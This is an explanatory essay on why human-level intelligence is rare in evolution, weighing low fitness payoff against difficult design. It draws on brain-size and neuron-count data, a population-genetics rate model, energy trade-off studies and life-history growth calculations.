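# Why high intelligence is rare in evolution: low fitness payoff or difficult design, and what each implies for building AI

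## Two possible reasons why high intelligence is rare

Biologists have no agreed definition of intelligence, but they mostly use the word for flexible problem-solving, which includes learning from experience, applying a lesson to a new case, finding the way home and keeping track of companions. Many animals do some of this. Only humans have accumulated knowledge over generations and developed technology from it. Here, "human-level intelligence" means the abilities that let a species do this. There are two broad explanations for its rarity. According to the low-payoff explanation, the brain behind such abilities usually reduces an animal's survival and reproduction more than it improves them, so natural selection seldom favours it. According to the design-difficulty explanation, workable designs for intelligence are hard to find, however much they would help an animal that had one. The difference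 matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because an engineer has to find a workable design, but that design doesn't have to help an animal survive and reproduce.

Most lineages never evolved large brains. The exceptions include primates, dolphins, elephants, parrots and crows, whose brains are large in absolute terms or for their bodies and were not inherited from one large-brained ancestor. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) examined fossil groups that were probably warm-blooded and found a marked increase in relative brain size in only a few: the mammals and their nearest relatives, the dinosaur group that includes birds, and probably the flying pterosaurs. The ceratosaurs, another group of dinosaurs, kept small brains for roughly 150 million years.

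Human-level intelligence is far rarer than that, with a single known case. In *Can SETI Succeed?* (1995), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr guessed that as many as 50 billion species have existed and observed that one of them founded a civilisation. How rare this makes intelligence depends on what counts as a chance to evolve it. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus points out that if every species is a separate chance, the odds are about one in ten million even for living species alone, but if the Earth is one chance, intelligence has evolved every time. Closely related species are hardly independent trials. No way of counting explains why the other species did not evolve human-level intelligence.

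### Brain size, neuron number and intelligence

Much of the evidence in this field concerns brains, because researchers can weigh a brain or take a cast of the inside of a fossil skull but have no comparable way to measure intelligence.

Absolute brain size is the simplest measure, but humans do not have the largest brains. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) describes an African elephant brain that weighed 4.6 kilograms, about three times as much as a human brain. Bigger bodies need more brain tissue for sensation and movement, however, so a large brain may reflect little more than a large body.

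Relative brain size corrects for this by comparing an animal's brain with the brain one would expect at its body size. The best-known version is the encephalization quotient, or EQ:

EQ = actual brain mass ÷ brain mass expected for that body mass

Humans have an encephalization quotient (EQ) of about 7 or 8, whales and dolphins around 3, and the African elephant 1.3, which is similar to a squirrel's. The ranking looks right at the top but goes wrong lower down, where capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, although the apes behave more flexibly. The score also depends on the comparison group. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives humans an EQ of seven relative to other mammals but only three relative to other primates. A lineage can also raise its EQ by evolving a smaller body, without adding any brain tissue, and *Why big brains?*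 describes evidence that carnivore brains have lagged behind changes in body size in this way. In *A Farewell to the Encephalization Quotient* (2021), van Schaik, Triki and colleagues proposed a replacement for use in primates.

Comparing brains by neuron count assumes that neurons are the brain's basic processing units. The elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but 97.5 per cent are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Its cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that supports much of mammalian learning and planning, weighs twice as much as a human's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in humans. For some years whales seemed harder to explain, because an earlier estimate gave the minke whale 12.8 billion cortical neurons. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*,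 Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) broke down half of one whale's brain into a suspension of cell nuclei, counted samples of it, and estimated 3.2 billion neurons for the whole cortex. This estimate comes from one animal, but it puts the minke whale alongside macaques, baboons and macaws, and below the great apes.

So humans may well have more cortical neurons than any other animal, but treating that count as a measure of intelligence requires further evidence. Caspar and colleagues think the correlation between the two is too noisy to support predictions about behaviour. Body size alone accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, and humans have roughly the number expected for a primate of their weight. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* reports that, among primates, brain size predicts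 scores of cognitive ability better than EQ does, and body size predicts them better still. Few people would treat body size as a measure of intelligence, and the paper attributes the result partly to poor data on cognitive ability.

Choosing a better measurement may not solve the problem. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, criticise treating intelligence as one general computing capacity that grows with the volume or neuron number of the "higher" brain regions. Insects manage a surprising range of learning tasks with something like 100,000 neurons each, and Dornhaus notes that knowing a species has one cognitive skill is a poor guide to whether it has others. A large brain is good evidence that the animal uses a lot of energy to grow and maintain it, but much weaker evidence that the animal is intelligent.

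### Mayr's two reasons

Mayr's article opened a debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan over SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which astronomers listen for radio signals from other civilisations. The Planetary Society reprinted the exchange as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996). Sagan supported the search, but Mayr put its chance of success at practically zero, largely because he thought high intelligence was so unlikely to evolve. He wrote that it had originated only once, while eyes and bioluminescence had originated scores of times.

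He could "think of only two possible reasons for this rarity." High intelligence may be "not at all favored by natural selection", given that millions of species get along fine without it, or it may be "extraordinarily difficult to acquire".

This looks like the contrast between low payoff and difficult design, and the wording supports that reading, but Mayr's evidence for difficulty is mostly about the demands of a large brain and the conditions that made them bearable. He cited the very high energy requirements of brains, which he thought explained why only birds and mammals have any grade of intelligence. He also cited S. Stanley's suggestion that human ancestors had to stop living in trees entirely before mothers' arms were free to carry helpless babies through the last stages of brain growth. An animal's inability to feed a large brain, or to carry an infant while its brain grows, does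 not mean that it lacks a design for one. Mayr came closest to a claim about design when he called the step from "some intelligence" to "high intelligence" a very big one, but his evidence was how late the big brain appeared in the human lineage, which is compatible with either reason.

Sagan agreed that evolution has no foresight, but he thought that intelligence gives an animal an advantage, "other things being equal", and he saw a general trend towards it in the fossil record. Mayr replied that if smartness were better, bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart, and they never had. Among more than 28 animal phyla, he said, only the chordates (the group that includes vertebrates) had become smart, with the octopus and its relatives a doubtful second case. Sagan answered that bacteria and protists had evolved smartness, since humans descend from them. This is a fair debating point,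 but it doesn't explain why the remaining bacteria never became smart.

Neither argument is decisive. Sagan's "other things being equal" leaves out the costs on which the low-payoff explanation depends. Mayr's long list of lineages that never evolved high intelligence is consistent with both of his reasons: a fungus may have no brain because a brain would do it no good, or because no series of small changes leads from a fungus to a brain. Sagan's most useful point was that evolution only has to produce some creature able to build and operate a radio telescope, without repeating the human body or the human route. There may be many paths to such a creature, each unlikely, whose probabilities add up to something substantial.

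### Payoff and difficulty as separate quantities

Population genetics offers a way to keep the two reasons apart. Take a single heritable change that would make an animal more intelligent. It has to arise in some individual, and then it has to spread. Even a helpful variant usually disappears by accident in its first generations, while only a handful of animals carry it. The expected number of successes per generation is roughly

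rate ≈ N × U × 2s

where N is the number of births per generation, U is the chance that any one birth carries a new, workable variant, and s is the variant's advantage in fitness, meaning the expected number of descendants its carriers leave compared with non-carriers. An s of 0.01 means 1 per cent more. The term 2s is the chance that a single new copy survives the early accidents and spreads through the population, an approximation that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane derived in 1927. McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, give the same product as 2Nu × 2s. Their u is a rate per gene copy, and since each animal carries two copies, U absorbs the extra 2. The approximation holds up well for small advantages: a simulation in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* followed single variants in a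 virtual population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of s, and the results stayed close to 2s until s grew large.

Low payoff means s is zero or negative, and difficult design means U is tiny. The following cases assume N = 100,000.

| Situation | U | s | Chance that one copy spreads | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and easy to find | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 1 in 50 | 50 generations |
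| Useful but hard to find | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 1 in 50 | 500 million generations |
| Easy to find, no net benefit | 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 1 in 200,000 | 200,000 generations |
| Easy to find, harmful on balance | 10⁻⁵ | −0.01 | effectively nil | effectively for ever |

In the easy case, one animal per generation is born with the variant, and one in fifty of these variants spreads through the population, so the average wait is 50 generations. If U is only 10⁻¹², the wait becomes 500 million generations. For an animal that breeds at age ten, that is five billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. If the variant gives no advantage (s = 0), the 2s rule no longer applies, but the variant can still spread by chance, with probability 1/(2N).

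Calculating a harmful variant's chance of spreading requires a fuller formula, 2s ÷ (1 − e^(−4Ns)), which follows from a result Sewall Wright published in 1938. When s is −0.01, this chance is a decimal with more than 1,700 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Even raising U a billionfold would make no practical difference.

That last case makes evolutionary history harder to interpret. The factors multiply, so if one is close to zero, the product is too, whatever the others are. If large brains brought no net fitness benefit in nearly every lineage, we can infer almost nothing about U from their rarity. Evidence of low payoff therefore removes one reason to believe that intelligence is hard to design, but it is not a reason to believe that it is easy, since both obstacles may have been present.

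The equation describes a single genetic change, but a real increase in intelligence involves many. Each has its own U and s, and its s depends on the animal's food, its body and the changes that came before. Selection can also act without a new mutation. McCandlish and Stoltzfus recount that Haldane, Wright and their contemporary R. A. Fisher believed evolution works mostly on variation already present in a population, with sexual recombination assembling combinations that would otherwise be extremely rare.

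The two explanations can also overlap when a design takes several steps to evolve. Biologists call it a fitness valley when a finished design would be useful but its intermediate versions are worse than nothing. *A general multi-scale description of metastable adaptive motion across fitness valleys* explains that carriers of the intermediate versions tend to die out before the next necessary mutation arrives, so most attempts to cross the valley fail. The low payoff of the intermediate versions therefore makes the finished design hard to reach. It makes sense to count fitness valleys as design difficulty, because the finished design would have increased fitness.

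### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an experimenter breeds only from the animals that learn fastest, or from those with the largest brains. This makes s, the selection coefficient, positive, whatever it was in the wild. If low fitness payoff held the trait back, it should respond within a few generations, and the animals should do worse in some other way, perhaps by having fewer young or a weaker gut. If workable variants are scarce, the response should be weak, or should stall once the population's initial variation is used up. A quick response wouldn't show that variants are available for every part of intelligence, because a species can have plenty of variants for a slightly larger brain and none for language.

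If high intelligence is rare because its fitness payoff is low, selection should also shrink brains where food runs short or a way of life demands less learning, and this should happen repeatedly in unrelated lineages. Difficult design alone gives no reason to expect this, since a lineage that evolved a rare and valuable design should keep it. Shrinkage is therefore good evidence that brains take a lot of resources to maintain, but not that they are easy to evolve, because losing a complicated organ takes much less luck than acquiring one.

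Mayr's comparison with eyes is useful because repeated evolution can help distinguish the two explanations. If suitable variants are common, similar abilities should evolve independently wherever the ecology rewards them, and the species that have them should share habits or circumstances that make a brain's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If suitable variants are scarce, the abilities should evolve rarely and correspond poorly to need, with many lineages lacking abilities that would clearly benefit them. However, it is hard to show that a lineage would have benefited. It also matters which abilities evolved more than once. Repeated origins of tool use or good memory don't show how hard it is to get from there to human-level intelligence, which has a single origin that fits either explanation.

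Sagan argued that life must be a probable outcome because it appeared soon after the heaviest bombardment of the young Earth ended, around four billion years ago. When he asked whether a similar analysis applied to intelligence, he conceded that nothing resembling a technical civilisation emerged for almost four billion years after that, which counts against intelligence being probable. If intelligence is rare because it is difficult to design, there should be long delays even after conditions become favourable, and the date of success should be largely a matter of chance. If it is rare because its fitness payoff is usually low, it should evolve fairly soon once some lineage has the food supply, body and way of life that make it worthwhile. The length of the delay alone fits both explanations, because the necessary variants may have been rare, or they may have been common but of no net benefit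 to any animal then alive. Telling the explanations apart requires knowing when conditions became favourable as well as when intelligence evolved. It also requires accounting for the fact that anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence did evolve, however improbable that was.

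## The case that large brains seldom repay their costs

Parker and Gibson (1990), in *Why big brains are so rare*, suggested that people who wonder why so few animals are highly intelligent have sometimes overestimated how widely useful intelligence is. They regarded intelligence as an adaptation rather than a by-product, and attributed its rarity to the large amount of energy big brains use and to "phylogenetic inertia", the tendency of lineages to keep the body plan and habits they inherited. High energy use supports the low-payoff explanation. Inertia is consistent with both low payoff and difficult design, since a lineage may keep its old body plan because changing it would not increase fitness or because suitable variants seldom arise.

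Isler and van Schaik (2014), in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, developed the energy argument into the expensive brain hypothesis. It holds that a lineage can evolve a larger brain only if its members take in more energy or spend less on something else, such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction. Isler and van Schaik suspect that nearly all animals would "benefit from being smarter if there were no countervailing costs", and that large-brained lineages differ from the rest mainly in being able to meet the brain's energy needs. Many species would then benefit from greater intelligence, but few can bear the loss of fitness from diverting energy to a larger brain or finding more food for it. The s in the earlier equation, a variant's advantage in fitness, is the benefit minus that loss.

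### How much energy a brain uses

Weight for weight, brain tissue uses about 22 times as much energy as muscle, according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*. An adult human's brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 to 25 per cent of the body's energy at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of resting energy at 3 to 4 per cent for most mammals and about 8 per cent for anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes). Most of the energy goes to neurons, which use it mainly to signal and to maintain the electrical charge that keeps them ready to signal, as *From fossils to mind* explains.

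A brain's energy use also rises quickly with size. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that across mammals a brain with 100 times the volume uses about 50 times the energy, whereas a body with 100 times the volume uses only about 31 times as much. The rise is steeper in primates. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that a brain's energy use is proportional to its number of neurons, and since primates add neurons in proportion to brain mass, doubling a primate's brain doubles its energy use. On this account, the human brain uses so much energy simply because it has so many neurons, about ten times as many as a rodent brain of the same size would have.

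A fixed energy use per neuron is only an average, however. The human cerebellum has about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons but uses about 10 per cent of its energy, while the cerebral cortex has roughly 20 per cent of the neurons and uses nearly 60 per cent of the energy, so the average cortical neuron uses more than 20 times as much energy as the average cerebellar one. Most of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, so they probably use much less energy than one would estimate from their number alone.

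The human brain takes its largest share of the body's energy during childhood. Older estimates had put the peak at birth, with 87 per cent of resting energy going to a newborn's brain and 44 per cent to a five-year-old's. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, recalculated these figures by combining existing PET scans of glucose uptake with MRI scans of brain volume. The brain's share of resting energy was 52.5 per cent in newborn boys and 59.8 per cent in newborn girls, and it rose to about 65 per cent in both sexes during childhood. At that point the brain was using over 43 per cent of a child's total daily energy requirement. Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014) places the peak share at age four and the peak in absolute glucose use at age five, when the brain uses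 twice as much glucose as an adult's.

Children gain weight most slowly at the same ages, and their growth speeds up again as the brain's share of energy falls. Kuzawa and colleagues think the body grows slowly to compensate for the brain's energy use. The match in timing supports this interpretation, but two things that change with age can move in opposite directions without one causing the other.

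An animal that runs short of food can burn fat and rest its muscles, but it can't safely reduce its brain's energy use. Isler and van Schaik point out that this use varies only slightly with activity, and that a temporary cut risks permanent damage. The animal must therefore be able to feed its brain in the worst part of the year, even if food is plentiful the rest of the year. Consistent with this, they found that primates whose energy intake varies more with the seasons have smaller brains relative to their body size. The pattern held separately among lemurs and their relatives, Old World primates and New World monkeys.

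*Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* reports that alpine populations of two rodent genera, *Peromyscus* and *Otomys*, have smaller brains than populations at lower elevations, and suggests that limited oxygen and fuel are responsible. Because the two genera belong to different families, this looks like repeated shrinkage under scarcity, which the low-payoff explanation predicts and the difficult-design explanation does not. However, other differences between mountains and lowlands could also affect brain size.

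### Taking in more energy

Humans seem to have fuelled their larger brains at least partly by using more energy overall. *The atlas of StW 573* puts resting energy use at 1,557 kilocalories a day in humans, of which the brain takes 27 per cent, and 1,370 in chimpanzees, of which it takes 9.7 per cent. The human brain therefore uses about 420 kilocalories a day and the chimpanzee's about 130, a difference of about 290. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016) found that, after allowing for body size and physical activity, humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, which is more than enough to cover that difference.

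The same pattern appears across species. Isler and van Schaik report that basal metabolic rate, the rate at which a resting animal uses energy, accounts for up to 35 per cent of the variation in relative brain size among primates. *Effects of brain evolution on human nutrition and metabolism* (2007) adds that primates with richer diets tend to have larger brains for their size. Neither correlation shows which came first. Better food may have supplied the energy for a larger brain, or a larger brain may have helped the animal find better food.

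Some ways of life make this route difficult. An animal whose gut has adapted to fibrous plants cannot easily increase its energy intake. For small animals, a brain that improves their decisions will not extend their lives by much if predators kill most of them whatever they do. Isler and van Schaik think this explains a difference in relative brain size between tree squirrels and ground squirrels, which differ mainly in their risk of predation.

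They also tested how much of the variation in relative brain size among non-human primates such factors could explain together. Maximum lifespan and the stability of the diet through the year accounted for 51.5 per cent. Adding newborn weight raised this to 79 per cent, and adding group size and help with raising young raised it only to 82.5 per cent. They concluded that the social benefits of intelligence are widespread, and that a lineage's ability to support a large brain determines whether it gains them.

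The figures support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to. Isler and van Schaik say that a long life may be either a condition for evolving a large brain or a result of having one, and the same doubt applies to newborn weight. Large brains clearly go together with stable food and long lives, but the statistics cannot separate what the animals needed to sustain a large brain from the benefits it then brought them.

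### Saving on the gut and other tissues

*The expensive-tissue hypothesis* (Aiello and Wheeler, 1995) makes the best-known proposal for how animals could save energy elsewhere to support a larger brain. It reports no significant correlation between relative metabolic rate and relative brain size in humans and other large-brained mammals. If the energy budget had not grown, some other organ had to be using less. The liver and gut are as metabolically demanding as the brain, and humans have an unusually small gut. Aiello and Wheeler proposed that the smaller gut offset the energy needs of the larger brain, which would have been possible once human ancestors ate food that was easier to digest. In 18 species of monkeys and apes, they found that larger brains went with smaller guts.

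The puzzle has since weakened, because the later measurements described above link brain size to metabolic rate in primates and show that humans use more energy than other apes. The gut trade-off also failed a much larger test. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, compared brains and other organs in 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. They adjusted for fat-free body mass, since a fat animal would otherwise seem to have a small brain for its size. As *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* summarises the result, larger brains were not associated with a smaller gut or a reduction in any other organ that uses a lot of energy.

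Studies of birds and bats had also found no trade-off between brain and gut size, although flying animals digest food so quickly that they may save little energy by shrinking their guts. Isler and van Schaik now reject the expensive-tissue hypothesis as a general rule for mammals. They still think it might explain the difference between humans and great apes, but testing this would require better data on apes' body composition.

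Larger-brained mammals did have less fat, though this result was a by-product of the gut study, and Isler and van Schaik want to see it confirmed in an independent sample. Fat uses little energy, so this trade-off differs in kind from the one Aiello and Wheeler proposed. Isler and van Schaik suggest that an animal can survive lean periods either by carrying reserves or by being clever enough to find food, and that carrying fat makes it slower to escape predators. Humans have both large brains and plenty of fat, perhaps because walking on two legs reduces the energy needed to carry the extra weight. In birds, the trade-off seems to be with muscle instead. Across 194 species, those with larger brains have smaller flight muscles.

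Fish offer an independent test. A fish's brain tissue uses as much energy as a mammal's, but its body uses less than a tenth as much, so the brain is a heavier burden. In *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014) tested five predictions on cichlids from Lake Tanganyika, a varied group of closely related species, allowing for body mass, sex and shared ancestry. They used water depth as a stand-in for metabolic rate, which falls with depth in fish. The last column of the table converts their regression slopes into the change in brain mass that goes with a doubling of each trait.

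| Trait | Fish / species | Predicted link with brain size | Brain mass when the trait doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water depth | 707 / 71 | negative | no clear change |
| Gut length | 490 / 54 | negative | 0.9% lower |
| Egg size | 461 / 43 | positive | 2.1% higher |
| Eggs per brood | 707 / 71 | negative | no clear change |
| Length of parental care | 373 / 37 | positive | 1.8% higher |

Three of the five predictions held, including the gut trade-off, but the effects are small. A tenfold difference in gut length is associated with a difference of only 3 per cent in brain mass. Guts may well compete with brains for energy in these fish, but on this evidence gut length explains little of the large differences in brain size between cichlids.

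The evidence within a single species is thinner. Tsuboi, Shoji and colleagues (2016), in *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, dissected 20 female Pacific seaweed pipefish, 20 males carrying embryos and 20 males without them. Brain size was unrelated to gut size in all three groups. Females with larger brains had less fat around their organs, perhaps because producing eggs takes a lot of energy, but males did not. The study compared brain size with several tissues in each group, so one significant negative correlation among 20 females is modest support for the hypothesis, and Tsuboi and colleagues call the overall evidence mixed.

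Trade-offs are also hard to detect by comparing individuals. A well-fed fish can grow both a larger brain and a larger liver, which hides the competition between the two organs. Breeding experiments partly avoid this problem, and guppies bred for larger brains developed smaller guts.

These tests are evidence against any single, universal way of saving energy for the brain. They are weaker evidence against the expensive brain hypothesis, which allows savings on any tissue or activity as well as a higher intake. That hypothesis is hard to refute because the energy has to come from somewhere, so finding a saving in one species or a higher intake in another is no surprise. The brain's energy use explains why intelligence is rare only if it usually loses an animal more descendants than the intelligence gains it. Organ weights can't show whether it does, because an animal with food to spare may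 lose little by feeding a larger brain.

### The costs of learning

A large brain would be less useful to an animal that could not learn, and learning also has costs. Dornhaus distinguishes the cost of building and maintaining neural tissue, which an animal bears whether or not it uses a skill, from the cost of using the skill. The cost of use can affect reproduction. Isler and van Schaik cite experiments in which fruit flies were less fertile after learning trials.

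Some of the most important drawbacks of a large brain may come from learning rather than physiology. An animal that is gathering information is not gathering food, and it makes mistakes until it has learned what to do. Dornhaus compares two kinds of bee. The solitary cactus bees of the south-western United States feed from a single species of cactus. They recognise its flowers from birth and know how to handle them, so they waste little time and make few errors. Bumblebees can learn to feed from almost any flower, and even from the tunnels and mazes that scientists build for them, but an inexperienced bumblebee may take a while to learn what a flower is. The bee's mistakes lead to some poor meals, but an animal that has to learn which predators to avoid may not survive its first mistake.

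Whether learning is worthwhile depends on how an animal's surroundings change. If the best behaviour stays the same for many generations, animals that inherit it do better than animals that have to discover it. If the best behaviour changes too fast, or the available cues are unreliable, what an animal learns is soon useless. For example, sticklebacks that live near lake bottoms are good at learning landmarks, but those in open water, which has no reliable landmarks, never evolved the skill.

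A narrow, inherited skill can also remove the need for a more general one. Reed warblers can tell a cuckoo's egg from their own even when the two look almost identical, but they will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their young. The likely explanation, according to Dornhaus, is that the warblers reject cuckoo eggs so reliably that they seldom meet a cuckoo chick, which has left little selection for recognising one. A bird with a better general understanding of what its chicks look like would rarely benefit from it.

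### Social conflict, mental illness and depleted food

Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution*, agrees that human-level intelligence is usually unfavourable but doubts that energy is the main reason. Other animals could feed a larger brain by eating richer food, processing their food, hunting together or moving more efficiently, and each gain in intelligence should make food easier to get. Powered flight also required major changes in metabolism and anatomy, yet it evolved several times. Arold also believes the design was not too hard to evolve, because the human brain is roughly an enlarged primate brain and many species already have some of the other traits required. Arold reasons that if neither energy nor design was prohibitive, something about intelligence itself must become more harmful as a species approaches the human level.

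This argument works by elimination, and it does not rule out one alternative. Arold acknowledges that nobody can yet estimate how likely a single species is to combine all the traits that human-level intelligence requires. If the combination is improbable enough, that alone would explain why human-level intelligence arose only once.

Arold's first candidate for the hidden cost is social conflict. Capuchin monkeys use tools and have complex societies, but they also spend a lot of time on activities that seem pointless or harmful, including a game of poking one another's eyes, and fights with other capuchins are their most common cause of death. As Arold acknowledges, this is only anecdotal. Showing that intelligence is to blame would require evidence that cleverer capuchins leave fewer descendants. Arold also counts caring for other females' young as unproductive, whereas Isler and van Schaik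 think such care can help a species sustain a large brain.

Arold's second candidate is mental illness, which may be more common in species with complex brains because complex networks break down more easily. For instance, longer repeats in one human gene seem to promote the early development of the nervous system but also raise the risk of Huntington's disease, which is fatal. In a review published with Arold's article, the psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that mental illness serious enough to interfere with reproduction seems to affect relatively few people. Arold's figure of one person in four includes conditions of every severity, and the economic burden that the article also cites does not measure lost descendants. In reply to other reviewers, Arold conceded that the genetics of mental illness is too poorly understood to support general conclusions about how mental illness relates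 to complexity.

In the best-documented example, long-tailed macaques on islands in Thailand have become so good at opening shellfish with stones that the shellfish are growing scarcer and smaller. If this continues, the technique may stop being worthwhile and disappear. But depletion harms every macaque on the island, including those that never learned to use stones, while the skilled ones still get more of what is left. Selection within the group can therefore keep favouring skill until the food runs out. Intelligence could still be self-defeating if whole populations died out this way, but Arold gives no example of a clever species that did, and Sternberg knew of no evidence that environmental damage had ever stopped human-like intelligence from evolving.

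The success of humans is a further difficulty. Arold describes them as one of the most abundant mammals on Earth and notes how quickly *Homo* spread across almost all of it. Today's population depends on farming, so it is weak evidence about the period when the brain was growing, but the spread began long before farming. Arold answers that human ancestors typically lived at very low densities, about ten individuals per 100 square kilometres, and that their brains grew quickly for reasons unrelated to their later uses. On this account, they escaped the worst of the conflict, and their descendants are only now experiencing the harmful effects. Low density can't be the whole answer, because orangutans are large-brained and semi-solitary and have not developed human-level intelligence. Human success is compatible with the view that a large brain would do most other animals more harm than good,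 but it is harder to reconcile with the view that intelligence becomes more harmful as a species approaches the human level, because the one lineage known to have reached that level colonised most of the world.

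## Slow growth, few offspring and the upper limit on brain size

Even with plenty of food, a clever species has to replace its dead. Large-brained animals do this slowly because they mature late and have few young, often years apart. Biologists call an animal's schedule of growth, maturity, reproduction and death its life history. If that schedule becomes too slow, a population cannot recover from one drought or epidemic before the next, however well its members cope in ordinary years.

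### From a larger brain to fewer births

Pregnancy and feeding young are the most strenuous periods of an adult female's life, and larger-brained offspring make them more so. Isler and van Schaik found that mammals adjust according to how developed their newborns are. Among mammals whose young are well developed at birth and usually born one at a time, such as monkeys and apes, the young of larger-brained species grow more slowly. Among those with litters of helpless newborns, larger-brained species have smaller litters. Both adjustments reduce the number of young a female can raise in a year.

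Young animals have their own energy problem, which van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) call the bootstrapping problem in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*. A brain acquires its abilities through practice and learning, so it does little to help an animal find food until it is nearly mature, but it needs a lot of energy early on. Young mammals have larger brains for their bodies than adults do, and brain tissue that is still forming and pruning connections uses more energy per gram than mature tissue. Young animals also need to play, often vigorously, for their brains to develop properly. But they are inexperienced, and adults can push them out of the best feeding places. A young animal that had to feed itself would therefore use more energy than it took in, and a larger brain would make the shortfall worse.

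Parents can make up the shortfall, but a mother who supports one offspring for longer usually has to wait longer before having the next. Her daughters also start breeding later, because they take longer to grow up.

A longer life should make up for some of this. *Large-brained mammals live longer* (2010) compared 493 species and found that those with larger brains for their body size lived longer and reproduced for more years, which it interprets as compensation for the late start. Isler and van Schaik accept that large-brained mammals breed for more years, but calculate that the extra years don't fully make up for fewer births per year. This is partly because a daughter born early can soon have daughters of her own, so in a growing population she adds more descendants than one born at the end of her mother's life.

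### How a modest delay affects population growth

The maximum population growth rate, or rmax, is the fastest rate at which a population can grow under ideal conditions. An equation that the ecologist Lamont Cole published in 1954 gives it from three facts about females:

1 = e^(−r) + b·e^(−rα) − b·e^(−r(ω+1))

Here α is a female's age at her first birth, ω is her age at her last, b is the number of daughters she has per year, and r is rmax. The equation assumes that every female survives to the end of her breeding life.

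In a growing population, a mother who has the same number of daughters later in life contributes less to future growth. If the population grows at rate r, a daughter born when her mother is x years old contributes e^(−rx) times as much as one born immediately. The population's growth rate is the value of r at which these discounted contributions add up to exactly one over a mother's life.

Suppose the females of an invented ape-like species first give birth at age 10 and then have one baby every four years until they are 40. Half the babies are female, so b is 0.125. Solving the equation gives an rmax of 0.060, or roughly 6 per cent a year. In a second species, females start at 13 and have a baby every five years, so b is 0.1. A third species follows the same slow schedule as the second but keeps breeding until 50.

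| Invented species | First birth | Years between births | Last birth | Daughters in a full life | rmax | Doubling time, no early deaths | Doubling time, 4% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 40 | 3.9 | 0.060 | 12 years | 35 years |
| Slow | 13 | 5 | 40 | 2.8 | 0.041 | 17 years | about 780 years |
| Slow and long-lived | 13 | 5 | 50 | 3.8 | 0.046 | 15 years | about 110 years |

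A three-year delay and one extra year between births reduce rmax by almost a third. Ten more years of breeding restore less than a third of the loss, even though females of the long-lived species then have nearly as many daughters as those of the fast species. If the long-lived females never stopped breeding, rmax would reach only 0.052.

The last column shows why a difference of a few percentage points can matter so much. A death rate of about 4 per cent a year at every age lowers the growth rate by 0.04. A fast population that had lost half its members would then recover in 35 years, while a slow one would need almost 800. At 5 per cent, the fast species would still grow, but both slow ones would shrink.

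These figures depend on all three species having the same death rate. If a larger brain cut the slow species' annual death rate from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, it would recover about as quickly as the fast one. Because rmax describes ideal conditions, it leaves out much of the survival benefit that a larger brain might bring. It is most informative about how populations recover from disasters that intelligence can do little to prevent.

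Age at first birth is useful for estimating population growth rates in real mammals too. In *Estimates of maximum annual population growth rates of mammals*, Hone, Duncan and Forsyth evaluated it as a way to estimate the maximum annual growth rate (rmax) of species for which nobody has been able to measure that rate in the field. They first checked that rates calculated from births and survival did not differ systematically from rates observed in wild populations.

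### Why clever birds outnumber clever mammals

*Why are there so few smart mammals (but so many smart birds)?* (Isler and van Schaik, 2009) examined whether real species show this slowdown. According to *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023), the study covered 536 species of placental mammals and estimated each species' maximum growth rate (rmax) from its maximum reproductive lifespan and the number of young a female has per year. Species with heavier brains had a lower rmax.

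Isler and van Schaik controlled for body mass in their regressions because large animals tend to have heavy brains and breed slowly, so body size alone might have produced this result. The link with brain mass remained, and they concluded that large mammals and birds tend to breed slowly because of the size of their brains.

That conclusion goes further than a regression can easily support, because brain mass and body mass rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate. In their 2014 review, Isler and van Schaik themselves warned about a similar problem with traits such as lifespan and age at maturity: when several traits vary together, the one measured most accurately will seem to matter most. Brain mass could have the same advantage over body mass, because an animal's weight changes with the season and its last meal, while its skull volume does not.

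Isler and van Schaik inferred that each lineage has a maximum viable brain size, which they called the grey ceiling. Populations with brains above this size grow too slowly to recover from crashes. They also adapt slowly, because long generations give selection fewer opportunities to act before conditions change again. Isler and van Schaik think this slow adaptation puts even orangutans at risk, although orangutans seldom die from predation or other outside causes.

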